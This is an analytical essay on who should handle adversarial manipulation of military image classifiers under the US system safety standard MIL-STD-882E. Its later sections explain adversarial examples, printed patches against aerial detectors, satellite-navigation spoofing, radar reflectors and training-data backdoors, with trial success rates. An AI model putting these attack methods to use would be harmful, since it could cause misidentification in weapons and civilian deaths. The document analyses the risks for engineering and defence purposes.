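# Adversarial Manipulation of Military Machine Learning: Safety Hazard or Security Threat?

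## System safety, system security and learned components in weapons

Adversarial manipulation of military machine learning is the deliberate alteration by an opponent of a military model's input or training data so that the model gives wrong outputs. Such models are learned components, which are parts of a system, such as an image classifier, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The problem concerns two engineering disciplines in the US Department of Defense. System safety identifies hazards in a weapon or other system and reduces their risk to an acceptable level. System security engineering finds weaknesses that a hostile party could exploit and limits the resulting risk. Specialists in the two disciplines use different vocabularies and keep separate records. If an opponent tricks a weapon's classifier and the weapon fires on the wrong people,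 both groups could plausibly treat the problem as theirs, but each could also leave it to the other.

### What learned components do in a weapon system

Green (2023), a Navy safety engineer speaking in a personal capacity, divides the work of learned components into five functions in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*. Detection determines whether something, such as a drone, is present. Classification determines what type of drone it is, and segmentation determines how many there are, how large they are and where they are. Prediction estimates a likely outcome, such as whether a platform will survive. Recommendation proposes the action most likely to meet the objective, and Green's example is whether or not to engage.

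The Ground Based Operational Surveillance System, which Green also describes, does the early part of this work. It is a mobile platform with electro-optical and infrared sensors, and its software applies machine learning to full-motion video to detect people and vehicles, track them and group them into clusters. Commanders use the results to follow events in their area. If the software misses a person or misidentifies a vehicle, the commander has a wrong picture of the area. If the same functions feed a gun, the error can lead to a mistaken shot. Errors also carry into later steps, because a tracker follows a misclassified truck as steadily as a correctly classified one, and a recommendation to fire depends on the earlier label.

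Militaries have long mistaken friendly forces for enemies, and they still do. The United States lost four fighter jets in apparent friendly fire during the Iran war, according to Abraham in *Iran war*. Learned components take over part of the judgment that fails in such cases, and since every vehicle in a fleet may run the same model, they may all make the same mistake on the same input.

In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) found no sign that early US use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the AI was introduced, although the timing does not prove that the software caused the rise. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike on a school in Minab,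 Iran. This is a practitioner's opinion about a type of risk and does not establish what went wrong at Minab.

Speed makes errors harder to catch. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### System safety

US military programs practice system safety under the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. The department amended it in 2023 to cover civilian harm, as two Pentagon engineering officials, DeLuca and Vega, explain in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024). System safety aims for acceptable risk from a weapon's first design to its disposal, within the limits of military effectiveness, time and cost.

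Its reasoning uses four linked terms. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers a hazard. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, damage or loss. A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally results in such harm. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. In an army truck, for example, corrosion in a brake line is a causal factor, brakes that may fail on a slope are the hazard, and the truck rolling into its own crew is the mishap. The risk depends on how badly the crew could be hurt and how often brakes of that kind fail.

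Engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability. Severity has four categories, and the highest, Catastrophic, covers any mishap that could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Probability runs from Frequent through Probable, Occasional and Remote to Improbable, with a further level for eliminated hazards. A matrix then converts each pair of grades into a risk level. A potentially fatal mishap rates High if it is Occasional or more likely, Serious if Remote, and Medium if Improbable, so its risk falls below Medium only if engineers eliminate the hazard.

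The process has eight elements:

1. document the safety approach;
2. identify and document hazards;
3. assess and document risk;
4. identify and document mitigation measures;
5. reduce risk;
6. verify, validate and document the reduction;
7. accept the remaining risk and document the decision;
8. manage risk for the rest of the system's life.

Little in this list is specific to weapons. Fairley, Pyster and Squires say in *System Safety* that much the same eight activities apply to almost any system safety process.

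Mitigation measures are ranked, and engineers first try to design the hazard out. If that is not feasible, they change the design to make the mishap rarer or less severe, then add devices that interrupt the sequence of events, then add warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone where a mishap could kill. A weapon relies on this lowest-ranked kind of measure if its main protection against a misclassification is an operator who has learned to distrust the display.

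### System security engineering

The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Department of Defense's acquisition staff, defines system security engineering on its *System Security Engineering* page as applying scientific and engineering principles to identify security vulnerabilities and minimize or contain the associated risks. Programs record the analysis in a program protection plan. The department's instruction on trusted systems, DoDI 5200.44, is meant to keep design vulnerabilities, and sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements", from impairing the military's ability to fight.

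Four linked terms help here too. A threat is a party with the will and the means to do harm. The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) defines a vulnerability as any weakness in a system's design, development, production or operation that a threat can exploit to defeat the system's mission or significantly degrade its performance. An attack is the act of exploiting that weakness. A loss is the result, and *System Security*, by Winstead, Chan and Willett, defines it broadly enough to include both the taking or destruction of an asset and its owner's failure to keep it in the desired state. For the army truck, the threat might be an enemy intelligence service and the vulnerability an unprotected port for updating the engine software. The attack would be installing code that stops the engine on command, and the loss would be a convoy stranded under fire.

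Engineers first identify the mission's critical functions by grading each function on four levels, from those whose failure would mean total mission failure to those whose failure would hardly matter. They then gather intelligence on threats, including those from suppliers, and search the critical parts for vulnerabilities. They use a function's criticality to assess the consequence of an attack, and the threats and vulnerabilities to assess its likelihood. The Department of Defense advises programs without threat information to assume a medium threat for components on the two most critical levels, because adding protection late may be too expensive.

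System security differs from system safety in two ways that matter for learned components. First, safety engineers prefer to estimate probability from how often something has happened, where they have representative data. Security engineers have to judge what an opponent can and wants to do, and the department's guidebook warns that malicious actors invalidate many assumptions about randomness and independence. Second, safety engineers measure harm by deaths, injuries and financial cost, and a single possible death puts a hazard in the top category, while the criticality levels for security measure damage to the mission. If a weapon destroys one friendly truck and still takes its objective, it has plainly had a catastrophic mishap, but people could disagree about how far its mission has failed.

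Winstead and colleagues describe system security broadly, as engineering a system to behave as intended despite any adversity, intentional or unintentional, and they list hazards alongside threats and attacks. They count people among the assets to protect and say that the discipline shares concerns and methods with safety. On that view, a security engineer has reason to care about a corroded brake line. The department's guidebook takes a narrower view, because its definition of a vulnerability requires an adversary who can exploit the weakness.

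### Three kinds of hostile manipulation

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites altered images that made models mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

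Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that the system accepts as real, such as a counterfeit satellite navigation signal.

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model makes errors, either generally or only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Behavior that stays hidden until the trigger appears is called a backdoor. An attacker can poison the data long before the weapon reaches a battlefield.

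### One wrong label, four causes

Suppose an army fields a ground vehicle that patrols with a gun and a camera. An image classifier labels each vehicle in view as friendly or enemy. It relies mainly on the camera image, but it also uses the patrol vehicle's position to check whether friendly units should be in the area ahead. When the label is "enemy", the gun turns to the target and a notice appears on an operator's screen. The gun fires unless the operator objects within a few seconds.

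MIL-STD-882E has five categories for the degree of control that software exercises. Software belongs in the top category, Autonomous, if no planned, safe intervention is possible before the mishap, and in Semi-Autonomous if there is time for one. It is debatable which category fits when an operator has a few seconds, a label and a camera picture. For a mishap that could kill, though, both categories require analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing, so the operator may save lives in the field but does not reduce the engineers' work.

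Suppose a friendly vehicle comes over a rise, the classifier labels it "enemy", the operator does not react in time, and the crew dies. At least four different sequences of events could have led to that label.

The friendly vehicle may have crossed a wet field, so that mud hides its markings and part of its outline. Or an opponent's agent may have painted a pattern on it in a repair yard, one that means nothing to a human but makes the classifier misidentify the vehicle. The friendly vehicle may also be clean and unmarked while an opponent broadcasts a false position signal. The patrol vehicle's receiver then places the patrol two kilometers from its true position, in an area where no friendly unit should be, and this leads the system to classify an unclear image as "enemy". Or the fault may date from months earlier, when the training set included pictures of this type of friendly vehicle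 labeled "enemy".

The mud fits the safety chain. It is a causal factor, the hazard is an armed weapon that may label friends as enemies, and the mishap is the shooting. The painted pattern fits the security chain equally well. The opponent is the threat, the classifier's sensitivity to such patterns is the vulnerability, the painting is the attack, and the crew is the loss. Yet the classifier's weakness may be much the same in both cases, and some remedies would help with both, such as requiring an independent means of identification to agree before the gun can fire. Other remedies are narrower, since guarding the repair yard would not address mud and requiring crews to wash their vehicles would not address a transmitter.

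The mislabeled images are harder to classify as a safety hazard or a security threat, because the labels alone do not show whether the errors were deliberate. A tired contractor may have chosen the wrong labels by mistake, or an opponent with access to the data may have introduced the same errors on purpose. Both could produce identical training sets and models.

Specialists have divided these causes in different ways. Green's list of safety causal factors for AI, which draws on work at the Naval Postgraduate School, puts mislabeled data among the problems of development and adversarial attacks, such as hacking, deception and false data, among the problems of operation. That list would include both the mud and the paint. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, so their taxonomy covers the paint but not the mud. Neither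 document binds a weapon program. Green gave a personal view, and the taxonomy is voluntary guidance on attacks that is not meant to assign work between military engineers.

A program office still has to assign responsibility for the wrong label. If the office enters the problem in the hazard tracking system, it goes to safety engineers and eventually to an official who must accept the risk before people are exposed to it. If the office enters it in the program protection plan, it goes to security engineers, who will ask about opponents and access. All four causes can lead to the same deaths. Does the cause determine which engineers must deal with the wrong label? If so, who deals with it at the design stage, when nobody can yet know what the cause will be?

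## What MIL-STD-882 says about accident and intent

Revision E of MIL-STD-882, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, does not mention enemies, attacks or sabotage, either to include them or to exclude them. Contrary to a common claim, it has no clause that expressly leaves hostile acts to system security engineers. If it did, the safety engineers working on the patrol vehicle could deal with the mud and leave the painted pattern, the false position signal and any sabotaged training data to their security colleagues.

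The case for exclusion relies on three words, "accidental", "unplanned" and "unintentional", and one sentence about the limits of the safety staff's responsibility. This support is weaker than the common claim suggests. On the most natural reading, a shooting that an opponent causes by deceiving the classifier can still be a mishap.

### How the definitions changed

The Department of Defense published the first MIL-STD-882 in 1969 and has revised it five times. Revision A was titled *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977). Revision C (1993) kept that title and presented the detailed work as numbered tasks that a program could write into a contract. Revision D, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), dropped the tasks as part of a reform of government purchasing, and revision E brought them back. The standard's two central definitions also changed over these revisions.

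| Revision | Hazard | Mishap |
|---|---|---|
| A (1977) | An existing or potential condition that can result in a mishap | An unplanned event or series of events that results in death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to or loss of equipment or property |
| C (1993) | A condition that must exist before a mishap can happen | As in A, with damage to the environment added and "Accident" as a synonym |
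| D (2000) | A real or potential condition that can cause such harm | As in C, without the synonym |
| E (2012) | A real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event resulting in such harm | An event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury or other such harm, plus negative environmental impacts from planned events |

In 1977 the Department of Defense illustrated its definition of a hazard with fuel. Fuel in an undesired location is a hazard, but the fuel itself is not. It makes no difference how the fuel got there, because a leaking seal and sabotage would create the same danger of fire. By analogy, a weapon that may mistake a friendly truck for an enemy one is a hazard whatever causes the error.

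Revision D best supports the view that vulnerability to adversarial manipulation is a safety hazard, because its definition of a hazard doesn't mention plans, accidents or intentions. A classifier's vulnerability to a painted pattern can cause death, which is enough to make it a hazard under that definition. Revision E ties the hazard to an "unplanned event", which gives an engineer who wants to exclude hostile acts stronger textual support.

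In 2012, revision E changed the definition of a mishap so that the harm has to be unintentional, whereas previously the event had to be unplanned. The two conditions usually go together, but when a weapon fires at the wrong target, one may be met without the other. Suppose the operator of the patrol vehicle sees the label "enemy", agrees with it and lets the gun fire. The shot goes as planned, and the operator means to kill the people in the other vehicle, though only because of a false belief about who they are. One could argue that this was not an unplanned event, and so not a mishap under revisions A, C and D. It is easier to count as a mishap under revision E, since the operator did not intend to kill a friendly crew. But revision E still uses "unplanned event" in its definition of a hazard, so some of the difficulty remains.

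The drafters are unlikely to have changed the wording with opponents in mind. The same definition extends mishaps to environmental damage from planned events, which would conflict with a rule that every mishap is unplanned. Revision E also introduced a separate task for environmental hazards, which covers the noise and emissions of a system in normal operation. The drafters probably needed a definition that included such side effects. If so, the word "unintentional" is poor evidence that they meant to exclude attackers.

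### Where security and hostile causes could fit

Revision E uses the word "security" only in its definition of a system specification, which lists security and privacy requirements alongside interfaces, computer resources and design constraints. Safety and security requirements can therefore appear in the same document, but no task covers what safety engineers should do with the security ones. Elsewhere, the provision closest to security is in the task on reviewing mishaps and concerns protecting privileged investigation data from unauthorized disclosure.

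Security is also missing from the lists of disciplines that safety engineers are supposed to work with. A contractor who writes a safety program plan under revision E must describe the program's links with other disciplines, and the Department of Defense gives logistics, maintainability, quality assurance, reliability, human factors, transportability and medical support as examples. The task for a broader hazard management plan has a longer list, which includes range safety, fire protection, lasers and industrial hygiene. The department's similar list from 1993 included nuclear, explosive and chemical safety. All of these lists are open-ended, so a program may add security to them. Still, if the drafters had meant to leave hostile acts to security engineers, they would probably have mentioned those engineers in at least one of the lists.

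The older revisions' account of what causes mishaps is better evidence for exclusion. In revisions A and C, and in the guidance attached to revision D, the department described mishap severity in terms of harm from personnel error, environmental conditions, design inadequacies, procedural deficiencies, and failures or malfunctions of the system or its parts. The list does not include malice, but an attack could often fall under another heading. The painted pattern works because of a design inadequacy, and letting an opponent's agent into the repair yard is a procedural deficiency.

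Revision E has no such list. Its hazard-tracking task gives hardware, software, human and operational environment as examples of causal factors. Someone who mislabels training data is a human cause, whether they do it from fatigue or on purpose. The operational environment may be an even stronger basis for including attacks, because analysts must consider it when they identify hazards, and the environment in which an army uses a weapon normally contains an enemy.

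However, the environmental conditions the department listed in 1993 were things like shock, vibration, extreme temperatures, lightning and electromagnetic effects. An engineer trained on such examples may not think of a person with a paintbrush as part of the environment.

Safety engineering has a precedent for addressing hostile fire. Revision E includes requirements for insensitive munitions among those that a program must identify and pass down to its suppliers. Engineers design these munitions to react less violently when fire, bullets or fragments strike them. In war, an enemy often fires those bullets on purpose, but safety engineers still try to keep the ammunition from exploding next to its crew. The precedent is limited because engineers can test munitions against a fairly standard threat, such as a bullet of a given size and speed, while an opponent who studies a classifier can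 look for the input that it handles worst.

Some of the analysis tasks do not depend on motive. In a functional hazard analysis, the contractor identifies what each part of the system does and considers what would happen if that function were lost, degraded, wrong or badly timed. For the patrol vehicle, the contractor would list "labels a friendly vehicle as an enemy" before anyone considered whether mud or paint might cause it. The contractor may then verify the protections with induced or simulated failures, and that task would allow a test team to drive a painted truck past the camera.

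The mud alone is enough to put the hazard in the tracking system, so the practical question is often whether anyone will add the opponent to its causal factors. If nobody does, the engineers may choose a remedy that works only against mud, such as training the classifier on more pictures of dirty vehicles, and record the hazard as under control.

### The limit on the safety staff's responsibility

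In revision D, the Department of Defense made all program members responsible for identifying hazards. Under that wording, a security engineer who discovered that painted patterns could fool the gun would have had a duty to report a hazard. The department left that wording out of revision E and, more or less in its place, stated that it does not intend to make system safety personnel responsible for managing hazards in other functional disciplines.

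This statement is the closest that revision E comes to a division of labor. In the foreword, it follows a recommendation that fire protection engineers, occupational health professionals and environmental engineers also use the standard. That context suggests a modest purpose. The Department of Defense was inviting other specialists to use the method and making clear that safety staff would not take over their work. A hurried reader could wrongly conclude that safety engineers have no responsibility for hostile acts because those belong to security, a separate discipline.

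The statement also does not determine which discipline is responsible for a particular hazard. It presupposes that someone else is managing the hazard. If the security engineers have never examined the classifier, the safety engineers cannot cite the statement as evidence that the hazard is being managed.

The department added that disciplines using the method should coordinate, because a measure that suits one may create hazards for another. For example, security engineers might make the patrol vehicle's receiver reject any position signal it cannot authenticate. If the software then treats an unknown position as an area without friendly units, the protection against spoofing makes a mistaken shot more likely. A safety engineer would probably notice this problem, but only if someone mentioned the change.

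The duty to coordinate covers only those "using this generic methodology". Security engineers who work from a program protection plan, with its own criticality levels and definition of likelihood, are not obviously using it. Read literally, the text leaves out the discipline whose work overlaps most with safety when an opponent is involved.

A program office can fix this through the contract. Task 101 requires the contractor to define how the hazard work relates to other engineering disciplines, and the government must identify which disciplines the task covers, which could include security. But the tasks bind a contractor only if the contract calls for them by number. If a contract cites revision E but no task, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, and these don't define how the hazard work relates to security.

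### Unintentional for whom?

The words "accidental," "unplanned" and "unintentional" all seem to exclude hostile acts. "Accidental" is the weakest evidence because it appears in the forewords of revisions D and E, which are not mandatory. There the department commits itself to protecting people from accidental death and equipment from accidental destruction, which shows what the drafters had in mind. "Unplanned" and "unintentional" appear in revision E's mandatory definitions, but neither definition specifies whose plan or intention counts.

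A standard for weapons needs the word "unintentional" because a gun that kills enemy soldiers does what its makers and users want. Without the word, every successful shot would be a mishap, and engineers would have to reduce the risk of it. The word separates harm that a weapon's own side wants from harm that it does not want, so the intentions that matter are those of the people who develop, field and operate the weapon. The spoofed shooting is therefore a mishap, because the army that owned the gun did not want the friendly crew to die, even though the opponent may have.

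The rival reading is that harm is unintentional only if nobody intended it. Ordinary English gives this some support, since people do not call a murder an accident just because the victim did not intend it. Revision C's use of "Accident" as a synonym for "mishap" also supports this reading. On this reading, if an opponent tricks the gun into killing its own side, the death is intentional and the shooting is not a mishap.

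The problem with this reading is that it makes the safety engineer's work depend on an opponent's motives. Suppose an opponent who knows nothing about the patrol vehicle broadcasts a false position signal to hide a supply depot from aircraft. The signal misleads the vehicle anyway, and a friendly crew dies. Those deaths would count as a mishap because the opponent did not intend them. They would no longer count as one if the opponent had sent the same signal to make the gun fire, even though the receiver, the software, the wrong label and the dead would be the same. Nobody can know at the design stage which kind of opponent the vehicle will meet, and investigators may be unable to find out afterwards.

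The reading based on the intent of the weapon's own side also has a problem, because it seems too broad. An army does not intend to lose trucks to enemy shells, so taken to its limit, this reading would make every combat loss a mishap that the hazard tracking system has to record.

Another part of revision E suggests where to draw the line. The Department of Defense requires officials to accept the risk before exposing people to "known system-related hazards". When a shell destroys a truck, the enemy's weapon does the damage, whereas a patrol vehicle's gun that kills a friendly crew does harm through the vehicle's own function, working on bad information. The line is not perfectly sharp, since thin armor is also a feature of the truck, but a gun that an opponent can turn against friendly troops is clearly a system-related hazard and therefore a concern for safety engineers.

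A contractor's employee who mislabels images to get soldiers killed is formally part of the development team. If every team member's intentions counted, sabotage by an employee would fall outside system safety, while the same sabotage by an outsider would fall inside it. That distinction would be hard to defend. It makes more sense to ask what harm the responsible organizations meant the weapon to do, and to treat the employee's sabotage as another possible cause of harm they did not intend.

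The broader reading is therefore better, although it remains an interpretation. A contractor with a fixed budget for hazard analysis may well prefer the narrower reading, and could use the standard's wording to defend it.

### Mishap reports and later hazard analysis

How officials classify a shooting also affects the hazard analysis of later weapons, because analysts use mishap records to identify hazards. The Department of Defense tells them to consider mishap data and lessons from older and similar systems. A contractor who compiles a preliminary hazard list must review mishap and incident reports on such systems. The program office has to help investigate the more serious mishaps (Class A and Class B, as defined in DoDI 6055.07, a separate instruction on mishap reporting) by analyzing the hazards that contributed. It also recommends changes to the equipment, especially those that minimize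 human error.

All of this begins once someone calls the event a mishap. If a commander attributes the friendly crew's death to enemy action, and the loss therefore goes into a different set of records, engineers on the next program may never hear of it. Their data could then make the classifier look safer than it is, because cases involving an opponent would be missing. This matters most in the first days after a shooting, when officials have to choose a category and may not yet know whether mud or an opponent's paint caused the error.

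A narrower definition of a mishap in the reporting instruction would not by itself narrow the engineers' hazard analysis, because Revision E's definition would still govern that work. When Revision E conflicts with a document it cites, its own text prevails, unless that document is the department's main acquisition instruction. The Department of Defense had warned in 2000 that other specialties might define the same terms differently.

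Information can also reach the hazard tracking system by other routes. After a weapon enters service, user feedback or experience with similar systems may reveal a new hazard or show that a known one is worse than engineers thought. The appropriate official must then accept the revised risk. Where the contract includes the relevant task, the contractor also reviews reports of software deficiencies for new hazards. A unit could reopen the question by reporting that its classifier keeps mistaking one kind of painted truck, without proving who painted it. These routes depend on someone recognizing the problem as a fault in the weapon, even though it may look like a success for the enemy.

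### Civilian harm and revision F

Revision E already covered civilians before the September 27, 2023 amendment on civilian harm that DeLuca and Vega explain. Under the 2012 text, analysts had to consider potential impacts on the public, and the severity categories did not distinguish between victims. The amendment names civilian harm explicitly, which makes it harder for a program to treat system safety as only the protection of its own troops and equipment.

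It is less clear that this brings hostile manipulation into scope. Concern for civilians widens the range of victims engineers must consider, but it does not settle whose intention makes a death intentional. Suppose an opponent manipulates the patrol vehicle into firing on a civilian bus to discredit the army. If the opponent's intention counts, the passengers' deaths are not a mishap, and engineers could disregard them even though the standard was amended for the sake of civilians. This odd result gives programs a further reason to prefer the broader reading.

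A future revision could remove the doubt. A draft of revision F dates from 2021, and by 2024 a working group had listed 62 gaps. The drafters could define unintentional harm as harm that the system's developers and users did not intend, which would put a deceived weapon within system safety. Many people believe the standard already excludes harm that an opponent causes deliberately. It has no such clause, but the drafters could instead add one and name the discipline that must deal with that harm.

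## How inputs, sensors and training data are manipulated, and what trials have shown

Safety and security engineers would both need to know how an opponent could cause the patrol vehicle's wrong label, and whether the method would work outdoors against a moving weapon. Researchers routinely fool image models on a computer. Printed patterns filmed from the air have worked much less reliably, and the best-documented deceptions in the field require little or no knowledge of machine learning. Poisoning training data takes fewer samples than researchers once assumed, although the largest experiments used language models rather than weapon classifiers.

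### How a small change produces a wrong label

An image classifier turns an image into a score for each possible label. During training, an algorithm measures how wrong the scores are with a single number, the loss, and adjusts the model's internal weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss. If x is the image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

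maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε limits the size of the change so that a person sees much the same picture. For example, it may let each pixel vary by no more than 1% of its range. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "enemy", minimizes the loss for that label instead.

The simplest technique, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This works because the small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of about 0.01, positive or negative, and adds up the results. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the total by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may well change the label. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out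 and would typically shift the total by about 0.01.

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a Marine Corps officer's thesis, traces the history of adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues published a gradient attack on trained models in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2014. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness as many small effects adding up across many dimensions, much like the arithmetic above. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models learn spurious correlations in their training data, and that training for accuracy makes them rely on these correlations more.

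Defenses have a poor record. Adding adversarial examples to the training data protects against simple attacks, but more complex attacks still succeed, and the model becomes less accurate on unaltered inputs. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting altered inputs.

Keeping a model secret also gives only limited protection. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study for the RAND Corporation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues attacked a classifier that correctly labeled 73% of a standard set of small pictures. With full knowledge of the model, they reduced its accuracy to 8%. They then imitated an attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data by building a substitute model and attacking that. The resulting pictures still reduced the original model's accuracy to 18%, because adversarial examples often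 transfer from one model to another. The team warned that results for other models may differ.

### Patches and the view from above

In all of these experiments the attacker edits the image after the camera has taken it. An agent with paint in a repair yard can't do that and has to change the vehicle itself. Researchers imitate this with a patch, a printed pattern that may contain any colors but covers only a limited area. Since the attacker doesn't know exactly how the patch will appear on camera, researchers optimize it to raise the model's average loss over many angles, distances and lighting conditions.

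Such a compromise weakens the attack considerably. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this effect by testing simulated roof decals on a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or not. A decal designed for one particular image, with no limits on its colors, made the model miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single unrestricted decal for all vehicles and views made it miss only 6.5%, and a printable one 3%. Published pictures of vehicles vanishing from a model's output can therefore mislead if the researchers optimized the pattern for the image they show.

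The decal works less well from farther away because a camera blurs any detail smaller than its pixels. In the simulations with the camera nearly overhead, the printable decal succeeded in 69% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 meters and in under 4% at 50 to 63 meters. It succeeded in 29% of cases when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees. Restricting the colors to those a real printer could produce hindered the attack less than expected, and strengthened it on three of six models of this type.

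Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that corresponded to heights within the simulated range. It succeeded once in the other three pairs, which they had excluded because the camera was too close. The trial was too small to show whether printing the decal had weakened it. If the true success rate were 13.3%, the chance of 21 failures in a row would still be about 5%, and the simulated rate for comparable views was 12.1%. Toy vehicles are also at best a rough guide to trucks.

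There is some evidence from real cars. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) concluded that physical attacks on these detectors were a realistic threat, depending on light, weather, season and distance. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results from 7,351 video frames of three cars, filmed from heights of about 40 and 60 meters. With a patch of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 meters on the roof, the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level at 40 meters, and to between 21% and 75% at 60 meters. Long strips laid around the car worked better than the roof patch in digital tests but generally worse outdoors, perhaps because small errors in placement mattered more.

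The two papers should probably count as one trial, since Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to the 2021 study. The trial also gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the detector. The outdoor figures compare patched cars with bare ones, so they include the effect of covering most of a roof with paper. In a computer test, a random pattern on the roof reduced the detector's confidence by 29%, against 73% for the optimized pattern. Shrestha and colleagues found a larger effect in their own simulations, where between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors came from adding any object the size of the patch.

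The attacks were less successful in RAND's outdoor trial. Zhang and colleagues had a drone film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, with patches on the vehicle or beside its route. In computer tests, the same kind of attack had reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches interfered with the models' ability to locate the Jeep only when the drone flew below about 100 feet. Above that, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that at realistic surveillance distances a patch might have to be as large as a football field. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective" in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a companion paper on what appears to be the same trial.

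That verdict is stronger than the trial can support. Two of the models were not designed for desert conditions, and one often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Hartnett and colleagues also acknowledged that they judged some results by eye and explored few of the possible settings. Still, their results and those of the 2021 trial together suggest that patches can affect aerial detectors at tens of meters but quickly lose their effect as height increases.

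These trials only loosely resemble the patrol vehicle's situation, because its camera looks at other vehicles from ground level, often at short range. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection (2025)* describes a more similar test, in which a pedestrian wore a patch printed on an ordinary sheet of paper while a car approached at about 7 kilometers per hour, with a phone filming from inside. The detector missed the pedestrian for longer than it did with competing patches. The test was simple, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully control light, weather or positions.

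There is a larger mismatch in what the attackers wanted. All of these trials mainly measured whether a patch could hide something, and none tried to make a friendly vehicle look like an enemy one. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left decoys and false detections to later work. They argued that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would let the detector find a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, because video contains roughly 30 frames per second and 1% of them would fail. A tracking program could follow the vehicle from those glimpses. (The gaps might be longer in practice, since neighboring frames show nearly the same view and probably fail together.)

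This argument is reassuring about concealment, where the attacker has to succeed almost all the time. Forcing one particular wrong label is usually harder than causing any error, but an opponent who wants one mistaken shot needs that label only for as long as the gun takes to turn and fire. RAND's conclusion that adversarial attacks pose less risk to the military than academic research implies therefore can't simply be applied to the painted pattern.

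### Deceiving the receiver or the model

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, so counterfeit signals with false timing can produce an error like the patrol vehicle's two-kilometer one. The software behind the receiver then gets a false position in the normal format and processes it correctly. Retraining the classifier on more pictures wouldn't correct the position, though a system that gave position less weight would be less affected by the error.

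With a painted pattern, by contrast, the camera records the paint accurately, but the classifier classifies the image incorrectly. A better camera might help the attacker by resolving more of the pattern.

Engineers need to know which part of a system an opponent has deceived, as a study of radar shows. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image. Zhang and colleagues simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on military vehicles and tested a model trained to find and identify the vehicles. Its average precision, a score for both tasks together, fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the model on images that included reflectors, its score recovered to 56%, so the weakness had been largely in the model.

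An opponent with a suitable transmitter could instead add noise or false objects to the radar image. This would also deceive human analysts, because it exploits how radar works rather than how the model learned. RAND did not test this attack, and noted that it would require very accurate tracking of the aircraft carrying the radar. Retraining the model might do little good, because the false object could look exactly like a real one.

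In arranged outdoor tests, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used false satellite navigation signals to mislead a small helicopter drone in New Mexico in 2012 and steer a yacht off course in the Mediterranean in 2013. Both vehicles relied on civilian signals, which lack the encryption that protects military ones. The evidence for the best-known military case is much weaker. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer said that his country had brought it down with false navigation signals, but no public evidence has confirmed this.

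The evidence that spoofing works outside a laboratory is therefore stronger than the evidence for patches, at least against unprotected receivers. Its effect on a learned component is less clear, because neither of the Texas tests involved a classifier that used position to decide whom to shoot.

### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who poisons training data changes what the model learns instead of the input it receives after training. Training selects the weights that minimize the average loss over all the examples. The attacker adds or alters some examples so that the weights that best fit the whole set also produce the error the attacker wants. Poisoned data is harder to calculate than an adversarial example because the attacker must predict how each change will affect the trained weights.

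In the cruder form, the attacker degrades the model as a whole, for example by assigning wrong labels to many pictures. The model then makes more errors of all kinds, and an ordinary accuracy test is likely to reveal the problem. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds pictures that contain a chosen trigger, such as a small colored square, and have the wrong label. The model learns the normal task from the rest of the data, and learns from the added pictures to give the wrong label when the trigger is present.

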